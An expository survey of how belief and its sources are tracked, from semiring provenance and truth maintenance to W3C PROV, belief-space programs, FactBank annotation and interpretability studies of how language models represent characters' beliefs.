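Suppose that the page, the call and the bus entry are reliable with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, independently of each other. Then $a + b$ gives 1.7, which cannot be a probability. The sum double-counts the case where both sources are reliable, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Subtracting this once leaves 0.98. Equivalently, the closing time loses its support only if both sources are unreliable, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$.

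If addition is redefined as $x + y - xy$, the numbers do not form a semiring, because multiplication no longer distributes over addition. The new rule gives the correct result for the closing time, and also for the 5:30 bus when its polynomial is written as $(a + b)t$, which gives $0.98 \times 0.9 = 0.882$. But the same polynomial written as $at + bt$ gives $0.81 + 0.72 - 0.5832 = 0.9468$. This is too high because the rule treats the two derivations as independent, although both fail if the bus entry is wrong.

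The solution is to keep the variables until the end. Sen and colleagues turn the polynomial into a Boolean expression $f$, here "($a$ or $b$) and $t$", and add up the probabilities of all the ways to make it true:

$$\Pr(f) = \sum_{\nu:\, f(\nu) = \text{true}} \;\; \prod_{x:\, \nu(x) = \text{true}} \Pr(x) \prod_{x:\, \nu(x) = \text{false}} (1 - \Pr(x)).$$

Each $\nu$ assigns true or false to each variable. Three of the eight assignments make the expression for the 5:30 bus true: all three entries are reliable (probability 0.648), only the page and the bus are (0.162), or only the call and the bus are (0.072). These probabilities add up to 0.882.

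Listing every assignment is impractical with many variables. If the expression can be written so that each variable appears only once, as in "($a$ or $b$) and $t$", the calculation takes time proportional to the expression's length. Many expressions cannot be written this way. In an example from Sen and colleagues, a query asks for cities with at least two members of staff, and Paris has three. Paris is in the result if any two of them are present, so its expression lists three pairs, and each person appears in two. For queries in general the problem is #P-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

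These figures also depend on the sources being independent. If the staff member read the hours off the page, the term for the call becomes $ab$ and the whole polynomial becomes $a + ab$. As a Boolean expression, "$a$, or both $a$ and $b$" simplifies to $a$, so the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.9.

If the two sources are independent, 0.98 is the probability that at least one of them is reliable. This is not quite the probability that the museum closes at six, because an unreliable source may still be right. The 0.9 and 0.8 have to come from outside the database, for example by checking how often each source has been right before. Provenance shows what a result depends on but not whether it is true, because false entries have provenance just as complete as true ones.

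### De Kleer's labels as Boolean expressions

Reducing $a + ab$ to $a$ is the same step as deleting a set of assumptions that contains a smaller sufficient one, which is how de Kleer kept his labels short. Any of these polynomials becomes a label if we multiply out the brackets, ignore coefficients and exponents, read each term as a set of variables, and delete every set that contains another. For the 5:30 bus, $(a + b)t$ becomes $at + bt$ and then $\{\{a, t\}, \{b, t\}\}$. This is the label de Kleer's system computed for the 5:30 arrival, with $a$, $b$ and $t$ in place of *page*, *call* and *bus*.

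In algebraic terms, the procedure adds three laws to those of the semiring:

$$x + x = x, \qquad x \cdot x = x, \qquad x + xy = x.$$

With these laws, two polynomials are equal exactly when they are true under the same assignments, so the result is a Boolean expression built from "and" and "or". *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) describes the link between this form and the minimal witnesses as well known in database research. *Argument Calculus and Networks* proves the corresponding result for truth maintenance, that a statement's label is its Boolean condition written as minimal sufficient conditions. The match is exact only when there are no contradictions, because de Kleer's system also deletes sets it has recorded as nogoods, and the polynomials have no equivalent of a nogood.

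The Boolean form discards information about how the query ran. Suppose a clumsily written query pairs each row of the museum's hours with every row for the same museum before reading off the closing time. The answer is still six, but its polynomial is $(a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$, with four derivations instead of two. Someone debugging the query would want to see the extra terms, but they make no difference to what should be retracted, because the label is $\{\{a\}, \{b\}\}$ for both queries. Cheney and colleagues report that, in general, equivalent queries can have different why- and how-provenance but have the same minimal witnesses.

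Circular reasoning shows the difference again. Suppose a rule also infers the closing time from the fact that the 5:30 bus leaves time for a visit. The polynomial $c$ for the closing time then has to satisfy $c = a + b + ct$. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

$$c = (a + b)(1 + t + t^2 + t^3 + \cdots),$$

so there are infinitely many derivations, one for each number of trips round the circle. In Boolean terms, the second bracket is true whatever $t$ is, because it contains 1, and $c$ is just "$a$ or $b$". If the page and the call are both withdrawn, the equation becomes $c = ct$, which would allow the closing time to support itself. Green and colleagues always take the smallest solution, which here is 0. That is the same verdict as Doyle reached by requiring well-founded support.

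### Negation and updates

A database handles an exception such as the holiday notice by subtracting one table from another, but a semiring has no subtraction. The usual substitute is *monus*, where $x \ominus y$ is the smallest $z$ for which $y + z$ is at least $x$. For counts, this is subtraction that stops at zero, and for true and false it is "$x$ and not $y$".

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) showed in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* that monus cannot satisfy all the laws people expect. They listed thirteen laws that hold both for ordinary tables and for tables with duplicates. Four of these leave monus as the only possible subtraction, but monus breaks another, $x(y - z) = xy - xz$, in some useful semirings. So no definition of subtraction can satisfy all thirteen laws in every semiring.

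For example, multiplication does not distribute over subtraction for clearance levels. "Secret" minus "top secret" is "secret", and multiplying that by "top secret" gives "top secret", the more restricted of the two. Multiplying each term by "top secret" before subtracting gives "top secret" minus "top secret", which is 0 and means that nobody may see the row. Two ways of writing the same query would therefore give readers different permissions. Amsterdamer and colleagues fixed this by annotating each row with the full set of clearances that allow access, which makes the annotations longer.

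There is still no agreed treatment. *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* (2025) keeps monus, on the grounds that failing some laws in some semirings is not reason enough to abandon it. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2017) instead gives a fact two variables, one for its presence and one for its absence. If $\bar{h}$ stands for the absence of a holiday notice, the closing time has provenance $a\bar{h} + b$. This suits a belief record better because it includes the notice's absence among the things the conclusion depends on, much as Doyle's OUT-list did.

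Updates cause problems because they change the rows that the variables stand for. Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch (2020), in *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries*, gave each update its own variable and introduced separate operations for inserting, deleting and modifying rows. Suppose the page's row has the annotation $a$, and an update $u$ changes it from six to five. The old row's annotation becomes $a -_M u$ and the new row gets $a \cdot_M u$, where $M$ marks a modification. Setting $u$ to 0 turns the old row's annotation back into $a$ and the new row's into 0, which shows what the database would have contained without the update.

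These expressions can grow exponentially with the number of updates if the system simply writes them out. Bourhis and colleagues found a standard form whose size grows only in proportion to the updates and the data. Their method covers updates that select rows by comparing single columns with fixed values, which is only part of what database users do.

### Sources for web data

Most of the assistant's information comes from outside any single database. RDF, a common format for data on the web, breaks facts into triples such as "museum, closes at, six". A triple has no place for a source, so most programs that store triples add a field. MadMode's *Using truth maintenance techniques in RDF stores?*, a blog post from the mid-2000s, describes several versions of this field. Some stores record the file that a triple came from. One program, cwm, kept a proof with each triple. Tim Berners-Lee, the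 inventor of the web, was settling on the name "why" for the extra column in another program, an idea that came partly from truth maintenance. A program that records only file names can remove everything loaded from the museum's page, but to find what it inferred from those triples, it needs something closer to a proof.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published PROV in 2013 as a common format for exchanging provenance between systems. *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a dataset. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. In the museum case, the assistant's lookup is an activity that used the page and generated the answer. The museum is the agent responsible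 for the page, and the assistant is an agent acting on the user's behalf.

In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart's provenance to a government dataset, to the step that grouped the data by region, and to Derek, who made the chart for an outside company. The primer also explains how to treat each version of a web page as a separate entity linked to the page as a whole. If a museum corrects the hours on its web page, this kind of record shows which answers used the earlier version.

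Unlike database provenance, PROV does not require anyone to compute the links. An activity may use one entity and generate another without the first having affected the second, as when a painter mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. W3C therefore defines a separate relation for derivation, but does not specify how to establish that it holds. PROV's core relations also do not record who believes a claim. If the user remarks that Ana thinks the museum closes at five, the remark would be attributed to the user, and Ana would appear only in its text.

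Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, combined PROV with de Kleer's sets of assumptions. They also added *appraisals*, which let different agents record different levels of confidence in the same item. In their fictional example, an intelligence analyst wants to know whether a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, was in the United States. The evidence comes from the ship's own transponder, a shipping news site and a Twitter post. The analyst can switch off everything the ship reported about itself, and the conclusion still stands. Also switching off the software that picks out names in text removes the conclusion, because both written sources had passed through it.

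The system can combine confidence scores by taking their minimum, maximum or average. None of these can exceed the highest score, so agreement between independent sources doesn't raise confidence, unlike in the museum example, where it produced 0.98. Friedman and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated Bayesian methods could fill this gap. They are more worried that the approach depends on every agent recording its provenance correctly, completely and in enough detail. They warn that the results may be misleading if an agent does not, and they would admit only agents that do.

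## Holders: separating what a text asserts from what it reports

If a user says "Ana thinks the museum closes at five," a provenance record can attribute the remark to the user, but the claim about the closing time is Ana's. A system that attributes both to the user may later treat the closing time as the user's opinion, or as a fact. Conversational programs ran into this problem early because they have to reason about people who disagree with them and with each other.

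The natural solution is to nest one record inside another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed writing $\text{ist}(c, p)$ for "$p$ is true in context $c$". If $p$ is "the museum closes at five", the remark becomes

$$\text{ist}(\text{user's remark}, \text{ist}(\text{Ana's beliefs}, p)).$$

A claim can leave its context only if a further rule allows it. In the museum case, each of these conclusions needs something that the remark alone does not supply:

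| Conclusion | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| The user believes that Ana thinks five | The user is sincere |
| Ana thinks five | The user is sincere and right about Ana |
| The museum closes at five | All of that, and Ana is right about the museum |
| The user thinks five | Separate evidence of the user's own view |

A network like Doyle's can represent these steps as justifications, with the extra conditions in their IN-lists.

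### Belief spaces

Martins and Shapiro's *Reasoning in Multiple Belief Spaces* describes a program for knowledge bases shared by people with conflicting views. Each user enters some basic beliefs as hypotheses. Martins and Shapiro call a set of hypotheses a "context", a narrower use of the word than McCarthy's. A context's *belief space* contains its hypotheses and everything the program has derived from them alone. The program stores each claim with the set $O$ of hypotheses used to derive it, much like one of de Kleer's environments, and the claim belongs to the belief space of context $C$ exactly when $O \subseteq C$. A search in one belief space ignores every claim outside it.

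In one example, a university uses the program to schedule a faculty meeting. Stu teaches a seminar in the morning, and Tony has a tennis game that leaves only the morning free. The program schedules the meeting for the afternoon when it reasons from Stu's schedule, and for the morning when it reasons from Tony's. Both conclusions can stay in the knowledge base, since neither man's context contains the other's appointment. If someone asks for a time that suits both, the program combines the two contexts, finds the contradiction and records that the hypotheses in them cannot all be true.

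In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one disagreement between Stu and Tony in such a shared knowledge base could be used to prove anything in the combined space. Martins and Shapiro (1988), in *A Model for Belief Revision*, avoided this by adapting relevance logic, which accepts a conclusion only if the premises bear on it. Their program also computes the set $O$ from the inference rule it applies, so it does not depend on a separate problem solver to report its reasons correctly.

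The program is built on SNePS, which stores knowledge as a network of nodes. Each claim has one node, however many other claims mention it. SNePS originally treated a node as asserted only if no link pointed to it. The node for "It is not the case that John hits Mary" links to the node for "John hits Mary", so the network includes the inner claim without asserting it. The same would be true of the inner claim in "Ana thinks the museum closes at five". But under that rule, the program could not assert that the museum closes at six while also recording that a staff member believes it, because the belief would link to the claim's node. The later version can do both because it tests whether a claim belongs to the current belief space.

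A user's belief space also includes every conclusion the program derives from that user's hypotheses, even conclusions the user may never have drawn. Stu, for example, may never have worked out when the meeting should be.

### Assuming that others agree

People state very little of what they believe. The user has never said that the museum has a door, but an assistant should still assume that the user believes it has one. Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, proposed assuming by default that another person's view is the same as one's own unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary.

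*Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification* (Ballim, Wilks and Barnden, 1991) describes ViewGen, a program that puts this into practice. ViewGen groups beliefs into *viewpoints*, each holding what one person believes about a topic, and one viewpoint can contain another. It stores its own beliefs, along with other people's beliefs that differ from them, and builds the rest when needed. Ballim and colleagues point out that a reader could work out what Gorbachev believed the US president believed about Colonel Qaddafi, but probably had not already stored the answer.

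In one of their examples, the program acts as a doctor. It believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, and it knows that John believes he is healthy. To construct John's view of himself, it tries to copy its own two beliefs into his viewpoint. It copies the belief about his height, but not the belief that he is not healthy, because that contradicts what John believes. Similarly, suppose an assistant believes the museum is open today and closes at six, while Ana believes it closes at five. The assistant would ascribe the first of its beliefs to Ana but not the second, provided it knows that the two closing times are incompatible.

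The default rule fails for the user, who has just asked when the museum closes. None of the user's stated beliefs contradicts six o'clock, so the rule would credit the user with already knowing the answer. Ballim and colleagues call such beliefs *atypical*. They include expert knowledge, secrets and facts about oneself, such as a person's number of fillings, which others would not be expected to know, apart from that person's dentist. ViewGen represents an atypical belief as an expression that only a qualified believer can evaluate. The user can then be credited with believing that the museum has a closing time without being credited with knowing what it is.

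ViewGen doesn't check whether the reasons for a belief carry over to the other person. Suppose the assistant relies on the museum's page, which Ben has said he never trusts. The assistant should then hesitate to ascribe six o'clock to Ben, even though he has said nothing about the hours. Ballim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for truth maintenance and that ViewGen had not yet addressed it.

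Beliefs can also move in the other direction, from a nested viewpoint into the system's own. Wilks and Bien thought nested viewpoints took effort to build, so they proposed keeping some of the results. In their example, the user believes that Frank dislikes the system. When the user mentions that Frank is coming, the system constructs the user's view of Frank to interpret the remark. Afterwards, "Frank dislikes the system" can remain in the system's own picture of Frank, with "its source believer stripped away". They called this *percolation*. A belief that contradicts one of the system's own does not percolate.

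Wilks and Bien meant this partly as a hypothesis about people, who sometimes hold beliefs without direct evidence. In a belief record it would be a serious fault. If the assistant had no belief of its own about the closing time when the user mentioned Ana, five o'clock could percolate into its own beliefs. A later correction about Ana would then leave that belief in place, because nothing would connect it to her.

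### Commitment in ordinary text

These programs received each belief already labelled with its holder, but a program that reads a newspaper has to infer the holder from the wording. In 2009, Saurí and Pustejovsky published FactBank, a collection of texts in which annotators had marked how committed the text's author and each source it mentions are to each event being real.

*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) explains the scheme with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The sentence's author is committed to Trurit having said this, so the saying event is true for the author. The phasing out is true for Trurit but unknown for the author, who only reports it. "Unknown" describes what the text commits its author to, so it can apply even when a journalist who writes "the company said" is privately sure that the company is right.

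The grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to these labels. Applied to the museum, the scheme gives roughly the following:

| Sentence | Does it close at five, for the author? | For Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana said the museum closes at five | Unknown | True |
| According to Ana, the museum closes at five | Unknown | True |
| Ana knows the museum closes at five | True | True |
| Ana doesn't know the museum closes at five | True | Unknown |
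| Ana admitted that the museum closes at five | Usually true | True |

"Ana knows the museum closes at five" commits the author to the closing time, while "Ana said the museum closes at five" does not. Linguists call verbs like "knows" *factive*. The author remains committed even when the verb is negated, as in "Ana doesn't know the museum closes at five." "Admitted" is less clear-cut. It suggests that Ana was reluctant to say so, and usually that the author accepts what she said, but the author can add that she was mistaken without contradiction. "According to Ana" attributes the claim to her just as "said" does, but it contains no verb of speaking, so a program that looks only for such verbs would not identify her as the source.

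When one report is nested inside another, a word like "knows" can commit the person quoted to a claim without committing the author. In "Ana said Ben knows the museum closes at five", "knows" commits both Ana and Ben to the closing time, but the author only reports what Ana said. A reader who treats "knows" as a sign of fact wherever it appears will mistake the closing time for the author's own claim.

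### How well language models extract holders

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on FactBank without training them for the task. In one version, a single prompt asked the model to find the events and sources and label each pair. In the other, a smaller model trained on FactBank found the events first. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers that it found. An answer counted as correct only if the source, event and label all matched.

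With the events supplied, OpenAI's o1 achieved the best F1 for the author's commitments, 78.9%, beating the previous best of 76.6% from a model trained on the task. For nested sources, the best F1 was only 25.3%, from DeepSeek's R1.

Such a low score might suggest that the models could hardly tell an assertion from a report, but Murzaku and Rambow's analysis of R1's errors on nested sources gives a more mixed picture:

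| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong source, often the author in place of the person quoted | 123 |
| Missed event | 77 |
| Marked an event that the annotators had not | 73 |
| Wrong degree of commitment | 53 |

R1 assigned the wrong degree of commitment in only about a sixth of these errors. Some of the others reflect FactBank's conventions, which are hard to guess. Its annotators counted some nouns, such as "acquisition", as events, and when a company was a source, they marked only the word "Inc.". Murzaku and Rambow had another model convert the sources to this format to avoid penalizing answers that wrote them differently.

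The conventions for events cannot explain most of the gap, though, because supplying the events raised R1's score on nested sources by only 1.2 points. The largest group of errors concerned the source, and naming the author instead of the person quoted turns a reported claim into an asserted one. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores are best used to identify which part of the task is hard.

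The test also removes a difficulty that arises in conversation. An annotator labelling a news report has no stake in whether Trurit is phasing out its routers, but an assistant may know that the person it is talking to is wrong. *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) found that models were better at acknowledging a false belief when it belonged to a third person than when the user stated it in the first person.

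Suppose the user says, "I believe the museum closes at five. Do I believe that it closes at five?" The answer is yes, whatever closing time the page lists. A model that replies "The museum closes at six" has answered a question about the museum instead. In ViewGen's terms, it has copied its own belief into the user's viewpoint, although the user's statement should have blocked the copy. Models do better with third-person beliefs, so the problem can't simply be an inability to represent mistaken beliefs. A plausible explanation is that developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and the assistants do so even when the question doesn't call for it.

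### Saying what one does not believe

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a person cannot sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. "It is raining, but Ana doesn't believe it" is an ordinary sentence. The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert, so the second half of Moore's sentence takes back what the first conveyed. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. Moore's paradox can therefore test whether a model distinguishes claims that a speaker asserts from claims that a speaker merely voices.

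Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran this test on eleven open-weight models with at most 36 billion parameters and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They extended each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", into a Moorean sentence ("but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ("but that's okay") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, as people do.

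A model could do this by recognising a famous form of words. Zheng and colleagues tried paraphrases and also put other material between the two halves, but no family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals. They then kept the sentence and changed the situation. In the new version, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and she reads this out and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance changed as follows, in percentage points:

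| What Robin says | Models reasoning first | Models answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the important control. "It's my turn" is not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and being in a classroom does not excuse her. For the most part, the reading exercise did not make the models more likely to accept this sentence. Their responses depended on which words Robin was reading out.

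Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about what Robin could properly say. They used a standard theory of how listeners interpret speakers. If $s$ is a situation the speaker might be in and $u$ is what she says, then

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the prior probability of situation $s$, $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in $s$ says $u$, and $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener should assign to $s$ after hearing $u$. If a speaker in $s$ would never say $u$, then $S(u \mid s)$ and $L(s \mid u)$ are both zero, however common $s$ is.

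What Robin may say depends on the rule she follows in making assertions. Suppose the sentence is "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is":

| Robin's situation | If she asserts only what she believes | If she asserts only what her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| She has checked it and believes it is safe | Would not say it | Would not say it |
| It is safe, but she has no evidence and no view | Would not say it | Would not say it |
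| She has seen that it is safe, but fear makes her believe it isn't | Would not say it | Could say it |
| She is reading the first half aloud and believes it is false | Could say it | Could say it |

Zheng and colleagues asked each model, in separate prompts, how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of twelve situations, and how likely each situation was given that she had said a particular sentence. When predicting what Robin would say, most models were closer to the rule about belief. They predicted that the frightened Robin would say the skywalk was not safe, and most ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when inferring Robin's situation from the Moorean sentence, many of the same models rated that situation as fairly likely.

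With reasoning, this kind of mismatch occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where a model's speaker would not say the sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, it occurred in 2% to 34%. K2-Horizon's largest model was consistent in every situation in both modes.

These rates depend partly on a cut-off. Zheng and colleagues treated a sentence as one the speaker would not say if its probability fell below a baseline, set for each model at between 4% and 15%. A sentence with a 3% chance in one situation would count as ruled out there. But if the sentence was even less likely in every other situation, a listener who followed the formula exactly would judge the first situation the most likely. Some of the mismatches may therefore be consistent with the theory, although the cut-off would not obviously explain why reasoning made them more common.

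The models' written reasoning also suggests that they did not use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 of these texts and found none that did so. When the sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the texts by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that assertion implies belief. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku used the rule to reject the sentence about half the time, although the context makes it acceptable. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

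A model can still classify a claim correctly by recalling a rule. In a version where Robin reads from her notes, one model's text described the first half of the sentence as a report of the notes and not an assertion of fact, the distinction needed for a belief record. Recall may fail in cases that no textbook discusses. No famous paradox involves the word "admitted", for example, and its correct reading can change with the next sentence.

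### From the reader's task to the model's own claims

FactBank and the Moorean sentences test how a model reads. Even when Zheng and colleagues asked about speaking, they asked what Robin would say rather than what the model would. A model could label every source in a document correctly and still leave out "according to Ana" when it writes "The museum closes at five" in its own answer. To test for that, an experimenter has to check what the model asserts when it uses the document, as well as its answers to questions about who believes what.

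The results also don't show whether a model records the holder while reading or reconstructs it when asked. Distinguishing the two would require examining the model's activations.

Moore's test is harder to apply to the assistant itself. An assistant can sensibly write "The page lists six, but I don't believe it," because the first half reports a claim. "The museum closes at six, but I don't believe it" would be as odd from the assistant as from Robin if the assistant were speaking for itself and had beliefs for the second half to describe. Robin's beliefs were written into the experiment, so none of these tests had to establish whether a model has beliefs.

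## How language models represent what a character believes

Researchers who search a model's activations for a representation of who holds a belief mostly use stories of a few sentences in which a character misses an event, because the character's belief then differs from the facts of the story.

An early result came from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In one of the paper's stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues gave both versions to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Some probes predicted whether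 the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and others predicted whether it was true for a reader who knows everything in the story.

| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy of the best head | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true for the reader? | 97.8% | 50% |
| Is it true for the protagonist? | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both at once | 79.0% | 25% |

Many heads did well on the reader's view, but most did no better than chance on the protagonist's. The 78.3% is still informative. The reader's view and Noor's agree when she sees the swap and are opposite when she misses it, so with equal numbers of each version, a head that carried only the reader's view would score 50% on Noor's.

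Mistral's answers had the same bias. When it had to choose between two descriptions of the protagonist's belief, it was right 95% of the time if the protagonist had seen the change. If the protagonist had not, it was right only 33% of the time and usually gave the reader's answer. Zhu and colleagues then steered 16 attention heads along the direction for "true for the protagonist, false for the reader". Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% when the protagonist had not seen the change, but fell from 95% to 85% when the protagonist had. Steering along random directions, or along the direction for the protagonist's view alone, had almost no effect.

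Steering changed the answers of a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, but did not clearly improve them. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the protagonist had missed the change, but fell from 73% to 63% when she had seen it. The share of stories where it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, while Mistral's rose from 31% to 58%. Steering seems mostly to have replaced DeepSeek's bias towards the reader's view with a bias towards the outdated view.

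Models also represent the protagonist's view less stably than the reader's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study by Bortoletto and colleagues on several model families. Representations of the reader's view stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, but representations of other people's beliefs shifted even when the wording changed in ways that should not matter. Larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably.

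### The lookback mechanism

A probe can find Noor's belief in the activations without showing how the model connected Noor to oat milk. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that connection through the model's layers. They wrote a set of stories, called CausalToM, that share the same structure. In one example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If the character neither filled it nor saw it filled, the right answer is "unknown".

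Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered questions about them correctly before any intervention. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The model gives each character, object and drink an *ordering identifier*, an internal mark for whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. The mark depends on order rather than on the word itself, so Carla would be marked as the first character if she acted before Bob.

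In a *lookback*, the model places copies of an identifier at two tokens. The earlier token holds one copy, the *address*, alongside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The later token holds the other copy, the *pointer*. The pointer goes into the later token's query, and the address goes into the earlier token's key. When the query and key match, an attention head gives the earlier token a large weight and copies its payload to the later token.

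Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gets to "coffee" in four steps:

1. It marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object, at their own tokens (layers 20–34).
2. At the token "coffee", it stores "second character, second object" as an address, with "second drink" as the payload (layers 33–38).
3. When it reads the question, it copies the identifiers of Carla and the cup to the last token as a pointer, by layer 34. The pointer matches the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
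4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself (layers 34–52). It leads back to the same token, and between layers 52 and 56 the model retrieves the word "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The best evidence for the last step is a patch that produces an answer that is wrong for both stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the vector at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. With a vector from a layer after 56, the model output "tea", as expected if the vector already held the word. With a vector from layers 34 to 52, it output "beer".

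Beer is the wrong answer to the first story and does not appear in the second. But the result makes sense if the copied vector means "first drink", because the first drink is beer in the first story and tea in the second.

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the model makes two copies of the identifiers. They swapped the identifiers at the character and object tokens and let the model recompute everything after them. The answer usually stayed the same because the pointer and the address had changed together. When they also held the drink tokens at their original values, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink.

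### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, she should also know about the beer. The model handles this with a *visibility lookback*. It creates an identifier at the sentence about who can see whom and later uses that identifier to retrieve information about the observed character.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a story in which the character can see the other into one in which she cannot, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying only the activations for the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither was enough alone in the layers between, but copying both together worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback in those middle layers would explain the gap, because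 replacing only one side leaves a pointer and an address that do not match.

Prakash and colleagues think the visibility lookback retrieves the observed character's ordering identifier, but stories with only two characters are not enough to establish this.

### What the model stores and what it leaves out

These results suggest that a model records part of what a character believes as it reads and works out the rest when asked. The word "coffee" comes before the question, and later text cannot change its vector, so the model must have recorded the link to Carla before it reached the question. But Prakash and colleagues had instructed the model, before the story began, to track each character's beliefs, and it may record less when it reads a web page without such an instruction. What Carla learned by watching takes effect at the question tokens, so the model seems to add it when asked, much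 as ViewGen built other people's viewpoints when it needed them.

The link works somewhat like the holder entry in a belief record, but it identifies holders by the order in which the text mentions them. A symbolic system may also use an arbitrary number for Ana, but she keeps that number from one text to the next. If one web page names Ana first and another names her second, the model needs some other way to recognise that both pages concern the same person, and these experiments do not test whether it has one.

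The mechanism also doesn't record why a character believes something. Bob believes the bottle contains beer because he filled it, but the address holds only his identifier and the bottle's. If a later sentence reveals that the tap was mislabelled, the model has no record linking the tap to Bob's belief or to anything it concluded from that belief, so it has to work out the consequences when it answers.

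Language models may barely distinguish a stated belief from an inferred one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" with stories where the model has to infer the colour from what a character saw. For each kind, they searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the answer. In base models (trained only to continue text), the directions for one kind also controlled the answer for the other, at 74% to 97% of full strength. These models therefore keep the colour in much the same place whether the text states the belief or the model infers it. The two sets of directions overlapped only in part, so the models may still encode the difference elsewhere.

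Steele and colleagues also gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The directions that represented the colour were found with questions about Anna but worked almost as well on questions about reality, so they did not determine which of the two colours the model gave. The model selected the colour at the end of the question. When they took a small component of the activations from a separate text about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, and inserted it at that point in questions about reality, the answer switched from red to blue every time, and never to the colour in the other text. Removing the component in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

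In one of the models, a probe on the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. This does not by itself show that the model relies on the colour word's representation to keep belief and reality apart when it answers.

The holder doesn't have to be a person, either. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three kinds of outdated information:

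| Kind | What keeps the old value | When it would be up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves | She sees it move |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | The photograph comes after the move |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()` before a change to `a` | `b = a`, so `b` changes too |

Attention heads in about layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the stored version was out of date, and later heads retrieved the answer. The patterns of influence across heads were similar for all three kinds of story. Steering the earlier heads with a direction from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering them with a direction from the belief stories.

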